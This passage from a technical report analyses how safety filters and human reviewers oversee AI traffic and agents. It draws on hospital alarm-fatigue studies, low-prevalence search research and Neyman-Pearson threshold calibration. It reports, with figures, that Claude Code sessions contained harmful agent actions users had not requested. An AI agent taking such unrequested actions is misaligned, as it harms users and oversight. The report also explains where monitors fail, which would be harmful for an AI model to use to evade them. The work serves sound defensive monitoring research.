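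Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and most of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% doesn't include those sessions, where the response rate is zero.

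Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A language model graded each one for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so the auto mode figure could be lower just because the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

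### Counting alarms and responses in hospitals

Hospital monitors trigger an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a threshold. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

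Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. That figure may not be typical, because 45% of the alarms came from one patient whose weak heart signal the monitor kept misreading. Many of the correct alarms were not useful either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, monitors gave 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. An operator measuring a filter's precision must likewise choose whether to count all correct flags or only those that someone needed to act on.

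Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how nurses responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues did not, in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 12.9% of alarms were actionable, compared with 1.0% on a general ward. They also timed how long nurses who were out of the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms. The table shows the modelled times, grouped by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

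| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Both higher groups differed significantly from the lowest, but not from each other. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. Nearly all the alarms were nonactionable, so patients with more nonactionable alarms also had more alarms in total. The study therefore can't separate the effect of workload from the effect of low precision. A nurse who has already checked the same child several times may also know that the next alarm is probably harmless.

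A larger study, described in AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), found a mean response time of over ten minutes, with less than 1% of alarms actionable. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists the number of patients per nurse and how long the nurse had been working among the factors that affected response, which suggests that workload matters.

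### Is it the number or the falsity?

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the explanations using the electronic records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, about vaccinations) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The team measured workload by the number of patients and visits. Its proxy for uninformative alerts was the share that repeated an earlier alert to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year.

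Clinicians with more patients or visits were no less likely to accept a reminder. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any one of them, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower chance. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, as it would have if clinicians had got used to them. These results favour low precision over workload as the explanation for lower acceptance, though annual visits are a crude measure of how rushed a clinician is during any one visit. Neither explanation fits the finding that clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders.

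Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, surveyed 216 nurses in Saudi Arabia and found a similar pattern. The average alarm fatigue score was 27.6 among nurses who put the share of nonactionable alarms below 30%, and 35.4 among those who put it above 70%. The number of patients per nurse made no significant difference. The nurses reported both their fatigue and the share themselves, so those with more fatigue may have rated more alarms as nonactionable. About two-thirds said they switched off or muted persistent alarms, much as Claude Code users turn off prompts.

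*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) observed nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after workshops on setting up monitors properly. The false share of alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9%, and the share that nurses answered rose from 43.1% to 62.1%. The higher response rate could reflect better precision, but the total number of alarms also fell, from 694 to 522. Nurses answered about three alarms an hour in both periods (299 in total before the workshops and 324 after), as one would expect if their time limited how many they could answer. The study had no comparison group, and the workshops also taught the nurses about the dangers of ignoring alarms.

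In three Swedish emergency departments, staff responded to the most severe alarms almost as quickly when there were more alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds, plus one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour. They confirmed less severe alarms in a median of 132 seconds, plus one second for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour. Technical alarms, such as those for a loose sensor, rose from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. If the relationships are linear, those 250 additional alarms would add two seconds to the response to a severe alarm and 52 seconds to the response to a less severe one. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider most important. However, confirming an alarm only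 means pressing a button at the bedside, and the researchers could not tell true alarms from false ones.

Ignoring an alarm can also be a reasonable decision. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, monitored ten newborns in a Dutch intensive care unit for 2,369 hours, during which 5,967 critical alarms sounded. Nurses who were out of the room when an alarm sounded came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. Yet in a questionnaire, the unit's nurses said they could handle the number of alarms, and most considered the critical ones relevant. They looked at a handheld device and considered what they knew about the infant before deciding whether to go.

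Nurses were more likely to come for alarms that lasted longer, and the median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, so many ended before anyone could have arrived. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The Dutch nurses did not always respond less often to infants with more alarms. They came within 90 seconds for 8% of the 75 alarms of the infant who had the fewest, and for 16% of the 1,284 alarms of another infant. An AI reviewer has less reason to wait for an alarm to pass, because a harmful exchange stays harmful.

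Recent reviews mostly find harm from frequent alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. This count gives a small interview study the same weight as a large trial. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. According to the review, the study relied partly on self-reports and collected data at a single point in time.

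Surveys of fatigue can also miss the worst cases. Some clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A company that asks its reviewers whether they feel overwhelmed might get reassuring answers from people who have stopped paying attention.

### False alarms against misses in the laboratory

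*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment that controlled how alarms failed. In it, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alarms caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

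| Alarm | Average response time to a failure | Sensitivity (d′) | Joystick error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 | 98 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 | 131 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 | 243 |
| 32 misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 | 182 |

Here d′ measures how well the students told failures from normal readings, like the distance between the benign and harmful averages in the running example. Students whose alarm gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than those with no alarm. They also did worse on both measures than students whose alarm missed failures, though the difference in joystick error was not statistically significant.

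The theory behind the experiment distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not checking the gauge while the alarm is silent. It predicts that false alarms reduce only compliance and that misses reduce only reliance, but in the experiment false alarms reduced both. Students whose alarm never missed a failure had no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent, but their joystick error was high even before any alarm sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway.

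It would be a mistake to conclude that AI filters should accept more misses to avoid false alarms. When the alarm missed a failure, the students found it themselves 95% of the time, because they could see the gauge and knew that failures were common. To allow for this, the formula needs another term:

combined catch rate = (1 − m) × a + m × b,

where b is the share of missed cases that people catch without a flag. With the alarm that missed 80% of failures, the students caught 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 96%. With the alarm that missed none, they caught 93%. But nobody reads the 998,537 exchanges a day that the filter in the running example passes, so b is close to zero. Among the commands that Claude Code's classifier allowed, where testers did see every one, b was still only 5%.

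The experiment also doesn't show whether the number of alarms or the share that are false matters more. The alarm with false alarms sounded 72 times and the other 8 times, so it was both more frequent and less precise. Dixon and colleagues suggest the number of interruptions as one possible explanation.

### When people stop expecting a true case

Rare cases are hard to find even when no alarms are involved. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's group in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

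Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people in effect raised their threshold, demanding more evidence before saying that a target was present. This shift averaged 1.80 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. People's sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from other items, did not reliably change. In Wolfe's experiment, the rise in misses corresponds to a threshold about 0.95 standard deviations higher, if scores are normally distributed and sensitivity stayed the same.

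An operator minimising total errors would do the same. In the running example, the threshold would be 1.50 if half the exchanges were harmful and 3.03 if 1% were. Reviewers who adjust in this way treat missing a weapons request as no worse than wasting a minute on a false alarm.

The average may overstate the problem for some reviewers. Larger studies found smaller shifts, which can mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was larger when people were told after each trial whether they were right, probably because they kept learning how rare the targets were. Reviewers of AI traffic seldom get such prompt feedback. In some related tasks without feedback, people instead counted more borderline items as members of a category as it became rare. A reviewer who rarely sees real misuse might then start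 flagging harmless chemistry questions. Most of the experiments used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, so they provide little evidence about a prevalence of one in a thousand.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people, with targets in 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, shorter shifts and more varied work might help more than any change to the filter.

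For reviewers who see only flagged items, the prevalence of harmful exchanges equals the filter's precision, the share of flags that are correct. In the running example, one exchange in 1,000 is harmful overall, compared with one in three among those flagged at a threshold of 3.09. This higher prevalence is one of the main benefits of a filter, and lowering the threshold reduces it.

Even when most flags are correct, reviewers may miss the rarer kinds of harm. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?* (2017), people looked for two classes of target at once. They missed 37.5% of the targets in one class when it made up a fifth of all targets, and 23% when the two classes were equally common. Similarly, if most correct flags concern hacking, reviewers may overlook the occasional one about a pathogen.

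### Why a looser filter can catch less

Loosening a filter lowers the combined catch rate whenever reviewers' response falls by a larger proportion than the filter's catch rate rises. In Anthropic's study, testers' response fell from 17% to 5% over a session. A filter would have to catch more than three times as much harm to offset that drop, which is impossible if it already catches over a third.

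The table applies two assumptions to the running example: that reviewers act on 90% of the harmful exchanges they see, whatever else is in the queue, or that their response rate equals the filter's precision. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) reports that earlier research found a pattern like the second among nurses, who answered about 10% of alarms if they believed that 10% were true.

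| Flags a day | Filter's catch rate | Precision | Combined catch rate, response fixed at 90% | Combined catch rate, response equal to precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 59% | 27% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 36% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 51% | 26% | 46% | 13% |
| 4,000 | 62% | 15% | 55% | 9% |
| 43,700 | 90% | 2% | 81% | 2% |

If reviewers respond at a fixed rate, a looser filter always catches more harm. If their response rate follows precision, the combined catch rate of filter and reviewers peaks at just under 18%, at a little over 500 flags a day, and with the filter that misses only 10% of harm, they catch almost none. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, only 56% of the alarms in the false-alarm group were correct, but the students still acted on 93% of the true ones because they checked the gauge before deciding. Reviewers who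 have the time and information to check each flag may respond at close to a fixed rate, while the response of those who click through hundreds of prompts with little context may depend more on precision.

Ancker and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many reminders per visit would lead to the most acceptances. If each additional reminder caused a 30% drop in the chance of accepting any one of them, the expected number accepted per visit would be proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ for n reminders. This peaks at three, and six reminders would lead to about as many acceptances as one. The typical clinician in the study got 3.2 per visit. But the 30% comes from comparing different clinicians, and nobody tested what would happen if the same clinician received fewer.

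### What a quota or an error rate can fix

The best reason to use a quota when people review the flags is that it directly limits their workload. In the earlier example of a tenfold surge in harm, the frozen threshold caught far more harm than the quota, but it also produced 5,631 flags instead of 1,463. If reviewers could still read only 1,463 of those flags, chosen at random, they would see 12% of the harm, slightly less than the 14% under the quota. The frozen threshold keeps its advantage only if the operator can find more reviewers. If the existing reviewers instead read the 1,463 highest-scoring flags, the result is the same as under the quota.

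But under a fixed quota, precision falls when harm becomes rarer. If low precision makes people respond worse, their responses will worsen even though their workload hasn't changed. Lowering the quota would help, but somebody has to notice the problem and decide to do it.

A fixed false-alarm target doesn't hold workload or precision steady, because workload grows with traffic and precision falls as harm becomes rarer. A stricter target reduces both the number of flags and the share that are false. An operator can therefore choose a target that suits the reviewers under current conditions, but it won't adjust when those conditions change. Keeping precision steady would require a rule that controls it directly.

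Neither a fixed quota nor a fixed error rate can make true cases common. A stricter filter could raise the share of flags that are correct, but reviewers might then go days without seeing certain kinds of harm. Operators can instead change what reviewers see. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried increased detection of rare targets. The group inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches where targets were rare. This also increased false alarms.

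An operator could do something similar by planting known harmful exchanges in the queue. With 100 harmful exchanges a day and the quota of 1,463, the filter sends 51 of them to reviewers. Planting about 300 more would raise the harmful share of the queue from 3.5% to 20%, but reviewers would have a fifth more to read. If the quota were strict, the planted cases would displace real flags. The operator could use the planted cases to estimate the reviewers' response rate each day to within about six percentage points, which it can't do from the number of flags or the approval rate. If the planted cases are easier to recognise than real ones, the estimate will be too high.

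## How does the Neyman-Pearson method hold an error rate?

The Neyman-Pearson method caps one kind of error and makes the other as small as possible. The original theory describes the best rule for someone who knows the distributions of benign and harmful scores. The running example assumes the operator knows them, so its thresholds are exact. A real operator has only a sample of labelled examples, and a threshold that gives 0.1% false alarms on the sample can easily give more on live traffic. Later work shows how to keep the cap, with a stated level of confidence, without knowing the distributions.

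### The best rule under a cap on false alarms

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the central result in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). Write p₀(x) for the probability density of an exchange x among benign traffic and p₁(x) for its density among harmful traffic. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x).

If L(x) is 100, exchanges like x are 100 times as common in harmful traffic as in benign traffic. A rule that flags every exchange with L(x) > k has some false-alarm rate α. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that no rule with a false-alarm rate of α or less has a higher catch rate.

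α limits the fraction of harmless exchanges that the filter may flag. Flagging a group of exchanges uses up part of α in proportion to p₀ and catches harm in proportion to p₁. L is therefore the harm caught per unit of α used, and the operator should flag the exchanges with the highest L first. In the running example, an exchange with score s has L = exp(3s − 4.5), which rises with s and equals 118 at the threshold of 3.09.

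A proof in lecture notes from LSU takes only a few lines. Let A(x) be 1 if the likelihood-ratio rule flags x and 0 if it doesn't, and define B(x) in the same way for any rival rule. Then for every x

(A(x) − B(x)) × (p₁(x) − k p₀(x)) ≥ 0.

Where A flags, L(x) exceeds k, so neither bracket is negative. Where A does not flag, neither bracket is positive. Summing over all exchanges turns the densities into rates:

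(catch rate of A − catch rate of B) ≥ k × (α − false-alarm rate of B).

If B stays within the cap, the right-hand side is zero or more, so A catches at least as much harm. The inequality also gives the minimum drop in catch rate from lowering the false-alarm rate. With k at 118, any rule that uses the same scores but halves the false-alarm rate to 0.05% has a catch rate at least 5.9 percentage points lower than A's.

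The lemma ranks exchanges by their likelihood ratio L, but a filter's score may rank them in a different order. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulate a measurement with mean 0 and variance 1 in one class and mean 1 and variance 6 in the other. If the second class is the harmful one, very low values are also strong evidence of harm, because benign values are rarely that low. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best single threshold on the raw measurement flags only high values and catches 40% of the harmful items, while a threshold on L flags both extremes and catches 47%.

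### Ties and quotas

If many exchanges share a score, there may be no threshold with a false-alarm rate of exactly α. Brown (2011), in *ECE531 Lecture 3b*, gives the standard remedy. The operator lowers the threshold v on the likelihood ratio as far as the cap allows, then flags exchanges exactly at v with probability

γ = (α − P₀(L > v)) / P₀(L = v),

where P₀ is the share of benign traffic. The monitor described earlier that flagged about 14% of benign transcripts at a score of 9 and none at 10 would need γ ≈ 0.71 to use up a 10% budget. Many operators would rather not let chance decide which of two identical exchanges gets blocked. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which studies detectors of AI-written text, also allows for leaving the whole tied group unflagged, which keeps the cap but gives up some catches.

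The best rule under a quota has the same form. Clémençon and Vayatis (2007), in *Ranking the Best Instances*, consider all rules that flag a fixed share u of items. For any such rule,

total error rate = 2(1 − π)f + π − u.

With π and u fixed, the rule with the fewest errors has the lowest false-alarm rate. It also has the highest catch rate, because every flag that isn't a false alarm is a catch. It flags the items with the highest probability of harm. An item's probability of harm is πL/(πL + 1 − π), which rises with L. In the running example, a quota of 1,000 flags a day results in 595 false alarms and 595 misses, and no other rule with the same quota makes fewer errors.

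The lemma therefore gives no reason to prefer an error-rate target to a quota. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) extends the result for quotas to cases where people change their behaviour in response to the rule. A single cut-off is still best, although in some cases the rule should select those below it.

### Why matching the rate on a sample is not enough

Suppose an operator scores 500 benign exchanges and picks the lowest threshold that flags at most 25 of them, or 5%. If the sample happens to contain too few high-scoring exchanges, the threshold will be too low and the true false-alarm rate will exceed 5%. This happens about half the time.

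Tong, Feng and Li tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 items each, about half of them benign. Benign scores had a mean of 0 and harmful scores a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Because they knew these distributions, they could calculate the true false-alarm rate of each threshold. The rate was 5% or less for only about half of the thresholds. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the sample, did no better, because all five parts come from the same sample.

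With exactly 500 benign examples, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 5% is about 55%. The true rate falls between 3.4% and 7.3% in 95% of samples, so some operators would get nearly 50% more false alarms than they had planned for.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues proposed a stricter way to choose the threshold. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The operator chooses the cap α and a tolerance δ, the accepted risk that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α, and then follows these steps:

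1. Split the benign examples at random into two halves. Train the filter on one half together with the harmful examples, and hold out the other half, which contains n examples.
2. Score the held-out examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest, T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ … ≤ Tₙ. These are the candidate thresholds.
3. For each rank k, calculate v(k) = Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ, summing over j from k to n.
4. Take the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, and flag any new exchange that scores above Tₖ.

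The sum in the third step is a binomial probability. The ideal threshold is the score that exactly a share α of all benign traffic would exceed. Tₖ is too low only if it falls below the ideal threshold, which requires at least k of the n held-out scores to be below that threshold. Each score is below it with probability 1 − α, so the number of such scores follows a binomial distribution, and v(k) is the chance of k or more. The operator can calculate v(k) without knowing the ideal threshold or the shape of the score distribution. The operator uses the smallest acceptable rank because a higher threshold would miss more harm.

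With 500 held-out examples and both α and δ at 5%, the rule lets 16 of them (3.2%) score above the threshold instead of 25. In the simulation, Tong and colleagues' thresholds kept the true error rate below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets, as intended. The safety margin lowers the catch rate. With 500 held-out examples from their distributions, it would typically be about 57%, compared with 64% if the ideal threshold were known.

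The guarantee holds even when scores are tied, because the rule flags only scores strictly above the threshold. *VoteAlign* (2026) notes this when applying the same rule to a detector of images altered to fool a model. Tong and colleagues also let several random splits vote on each item. They proved the guarantee only for a single split, but the cap also held with several splits in their experiments.

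More powerful models still need a separate calibration step. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, found that advanced neural networks for classifying molecules could exceed their intended error caps in 70 to 90% of repeated experiments, even when overall accuracy was high. Combining such networks with the umbrella algorithm kept the capped error at its target on four biochemical datasets. The software package *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends the algorithm to several ordered classes. An operator could use it to separate severe misuse, minor misuse and benign use, and to cap how often the filter rates a severe case too low.

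*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) also applies the idea to language models, using a filter that removes candidate words during writing if they seem likely to lead to an unsafe reply. The paper counts an intervention as an error if the reply would have been safe anyway, and tunes the filter's threshold to cap the rate of these errors at a chosen α.

### How many examples the guarantee needs

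The most cautious threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest held-out benign score, Tₙ. The chance that even this is too low is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the guarantee requires

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With δ at 5%, the method needs at least 59 benign examples for a cap of 5%, 299 for a cap of 1% and 2,995 for a cap of 0.1%. For small α, this minimum is roughly 3/α.

The minimum is enough for the guarantee but gives a strict filter. The table shows the running example with a cap of 0.1% and a δ of 5%.

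| Benign examples held out | Number allowed above the threshold | False-alarm rate on the sample | Typical catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.095% | 46% |

With 2,995 benign examples, the filter typically misses a third of the harmful cases it could have caught at the same cap. That loss becomes very small with 100,000 examples. Benign examples are easy to collect, so an operator with this much traffic has little reason to stop at the minimum.

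With a small benchmark, the false-alarm rate in calibration must be much further below the target. To be 95% confident of staying under a 10% false-alarm rate, Pramod and colleagues could have let only one of their 58 benign calibration transcripts (1.7%) score above the threshold.

A cruder bound can make the requirement far worse. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate a detector of unsafe text on m safe examples. If the threshold flags a share q of the sample, then with confidence 1 − δ the true false-alarm rate is at most

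q + √(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

This bound covers all thresholds at once, but its extra term doesn't shrink as q gets smaller. Reducing that term to 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 1.84 million examples, while the umbrella algorithm needs 2,995. For filters that flag one exchange in a thousand, the umbrella algorithm's exact binomial calculation is the better choice.

### Capping the miss rate instead

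The operator can swap the classes to cap misses. The operator then sets the threshold from the low end of the held-out harmful examples' scores, and the minimum sample sizes are the same. But harmful examples are much harder to collect. Anthropic's launch test of auto mode used 52 real overeager actions. Even if the filter had caught all 52, the test could not have certified a miss rate of 5% at 95% confidence, because a filter that misses 5% would still catch all 52 with probability 0.95⁵², or 6.9%. The lowest miss rate it could have certified is 5.6%. Anthropic found nine misses, which raises that rate to about 28%.

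Seven more examples would have reached the minimum of 59, but only for a filter that missed none of them. Allowing one miss takes 93 examples, and allowing two takes 124. Setting a threshold with only the minimum also causes many false alarms. In the running example, a threshold at the lowest of 59 harmful scores would typically flag about 23% of benign exchanges, or about 230,000 a day. An operator who knew the distribution of harmful scores could keep misses to 5% with about 88,000 false alarms a day. With 1,000 harmful examples, there would typically be about 109,000.

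Tong and colleagues faced the same scarcity with data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities. Only 60 of 6,365 records preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. Holding out half of them leaves 30, too few to certify a miss rate below 7.4% even at 90% confidence. Tong and colleagues tried three methods. Based on the best one, they suggested a 20% cap on missed mass killings for forecasters who would accept false alarms in up to 40% of other cases.

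Assuming a shape for the distribution of scores removes the minimum sample size. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the class whose error they wanted to cap, but the umbrella algorithm needs 59 held-out examples for a 5% cap. Their alternative assumes that the measurements in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, and calculates the threshold from estimated means and covariances. This works with any sample size, but the guarantee depends on the assumption being right. The method seems a poor choice for a filter with a cap of 0.1%, because the threshold depends on the extreme tail of the scores, where a small sample can't test the assumption.

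### Harmful examples in the benign sample

Operators often have no exchanges that have been checked and labelled benign, but they may have a large sample of ordinary traffic. Treating the whole sample as benign sets the threshold too high, even if only one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, because the threshold depends on the highest scores and most harmful exchanges have high scores. In the running example, a threshold that flags 0.1% of unlabelled traffic is the same as a quota of 0.1%, so the false-alarm rate is only about 0.06% and the filter catches 40% of the harm instead of 46%. If 1% of the sample were harmful, the threshold would rise to about 4.29 and the filter would catch only 10%.

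The cap on false alarms holds in both cases, so checking the false alarms would reveal no problem. Anthropic's quota of 0.1% of WildChat would have the same effect if WildChat includes harmful conversations with high scores.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports the same pattern for a related calibration method. Contamination usually makes the false-alarm rate too low, but can make it too high if the outliers score lower than normal items. This increase is tiny for AI filters with a strict cap. If 1% of the sample were harmful exchanges with very low scores, the false-alarm rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.101%.

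Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, adjust the umbrella algorithm for wrong labels. Let q₀ be the share of examples labelled benign that really are benign, and q₁ the share of examples labelled harmful that are really benign. Let S₀(t) and S₁(t) be the shares of examples with each label that score t or less. At threshold t, the false-alarm rate measured with the faulty labels exceeds the true one by

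D(t) = (1 − q₀)/(q₀ − q₁) × (S₀(t) − S₁(t)).

The operator can estimate S₀ and S₁ from the faulty labels alone, and the adjusted algorithm sets aside some examples of each label to do this. For each candidate threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the measured false-alarm rate at confidence 1 − δ and subtracts the estimate of D. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which the result is no more than α. When the labels are perfect, D is zero and the adjusted algorithm is the same as the original umbrella algorithm.

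In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the scores follow the same two distributions as in Tong, Feng and Li's simulation, but 15% of the labels in each class are wrong. A threshold of 2.52 flags 5% of the examples labelled benign, but its true false-alarm rate is 0.6%, and it catches 30% of the harmful items. The ideal threshold, with a true false-alarm rate of 5%, catches 64%. It flags 13.8% of the examples labelled benign, and the formula correctly attributes 8.8 points of that to mislabelled harmful items.

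For the unlabelled traffic in the running example, q₀ is 0.999. If the operator also has a clean set of representative harmful examples, q₁ is 0. At a threshold of 3.09, the filter flags 0.146% of the traffic and D is 0.046%. Subtracting D from the flagged share leaves the desired 0.1%.

This calculation needs the prevalence of harm, which operators rarely know. If they believe it is 0.2% when it is 0.1%, they subtract too much, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 0.15%. If they believe it is 0.05%, they subtract too little, but the cap holds and the filter still catches about 43% of the harm. Yao and colleagues therefore ask experts for a figure that is sure to understate the contamination. They found that even unbiased estimates do not make it highly likely that the cap will hold, presumably because such estimates are too high about half the time.

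Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, estimate the share of wrong labels from the data. They show that this is impossible without further assumptions, because different combinations of true distributions and labelling errors can produce the same data. They therefore assume that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a linear function of chosen features.

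They also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. This is doubtful for AI traffic, where people probably mislabel borderline requests more often than obvious ones. Their guarantee is also weaker than the umbrella algorithm's, since it allows the error rate to exceed α by a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, 1/√n is 1%, so the margin could be several times a cap of 0.1% unless the unknown constant multiplying 1/√n is small.

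### Limits of the guarantee

A cap on false alarms doesn't limit misses, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* points out. With the umbrella algorithm, a filter that assigned scores at random would meet the cap as well as a good filter, but it would catch almost nothing. The cap also doesn't keep the number of flags or the precision constant.

The cap applies to benign traffic as a whole. A separate guarantee for one group of users, such as chemists, would need at least 2,995 benign exchanges from that group.

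The tolerance δ applies to each calibration separately. An operator who recalibrated every week on a fresh sample, with δ at 5%, could exceed the cap in some weeks without knowing which. If the true risk were 5% each time, the chance of at least one such week in a year would be 93%. To be 95% confident about the whole year, the operator would need a δ of about 0.1% and at least 6,900 benign examples a week. Using the calibration set to pick the best of several filters would also undermine the guarantee, so *VoteAlign* chooses its model before the final calibration.

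The binomial calculation assumes that the held-out examples are independent, a limitation that Tong, Feng and Li acknowledge. Exchanges from the same user often resemble one another. If 2,995 exchanges came from 300 users who had each sent about ten nearly identical requests, they would provide only about as much information as 300 independent examples, which is enough for a cap of 1% but not 0.1%.

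Most importantly, future benign traffic has to resemble the calibration set. More examples can't fix a mismatch. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated detectors on curated prompts and then ran them on prompts from real users, and more curated prompts would not have helped. *VoteAlign* accordingly limits its guarantee to the population its calibration examples came from. *DualMem* (2026) tested a filter that discards spurious detections from systems that look for unfamiliar objects in images. The filter had a cap on how many real objects it could discard, which it stayed within for two detection systems and exceeded for a third. The paper recommends checking each system separately and, if necessary, choosing a stricter cap.

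*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) covers cases in which both benign and harmful exchanges have changed. Earlier methods allowed for changes only in the class whose error isn't capped, which is the harmful class when a filter caps false alarms. The paper's procedure uses old data to reduce both errors when those data are informative, and adapts when they aren't, so that outdated examples don't make the filter worse. An operator launching a filter in a new product could use it to combine many old examples with a few new ones, but would still have to collect the new ones.

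## What do conformal methods guarantee?

Like the umbrella algorithm, conformal methods set a threshold from labelled examples without assuming any shape for the distribution of scores. Their basic guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. But they need fewer examples, and researchers have adapted them to graded losses, moving thresholds and precision.

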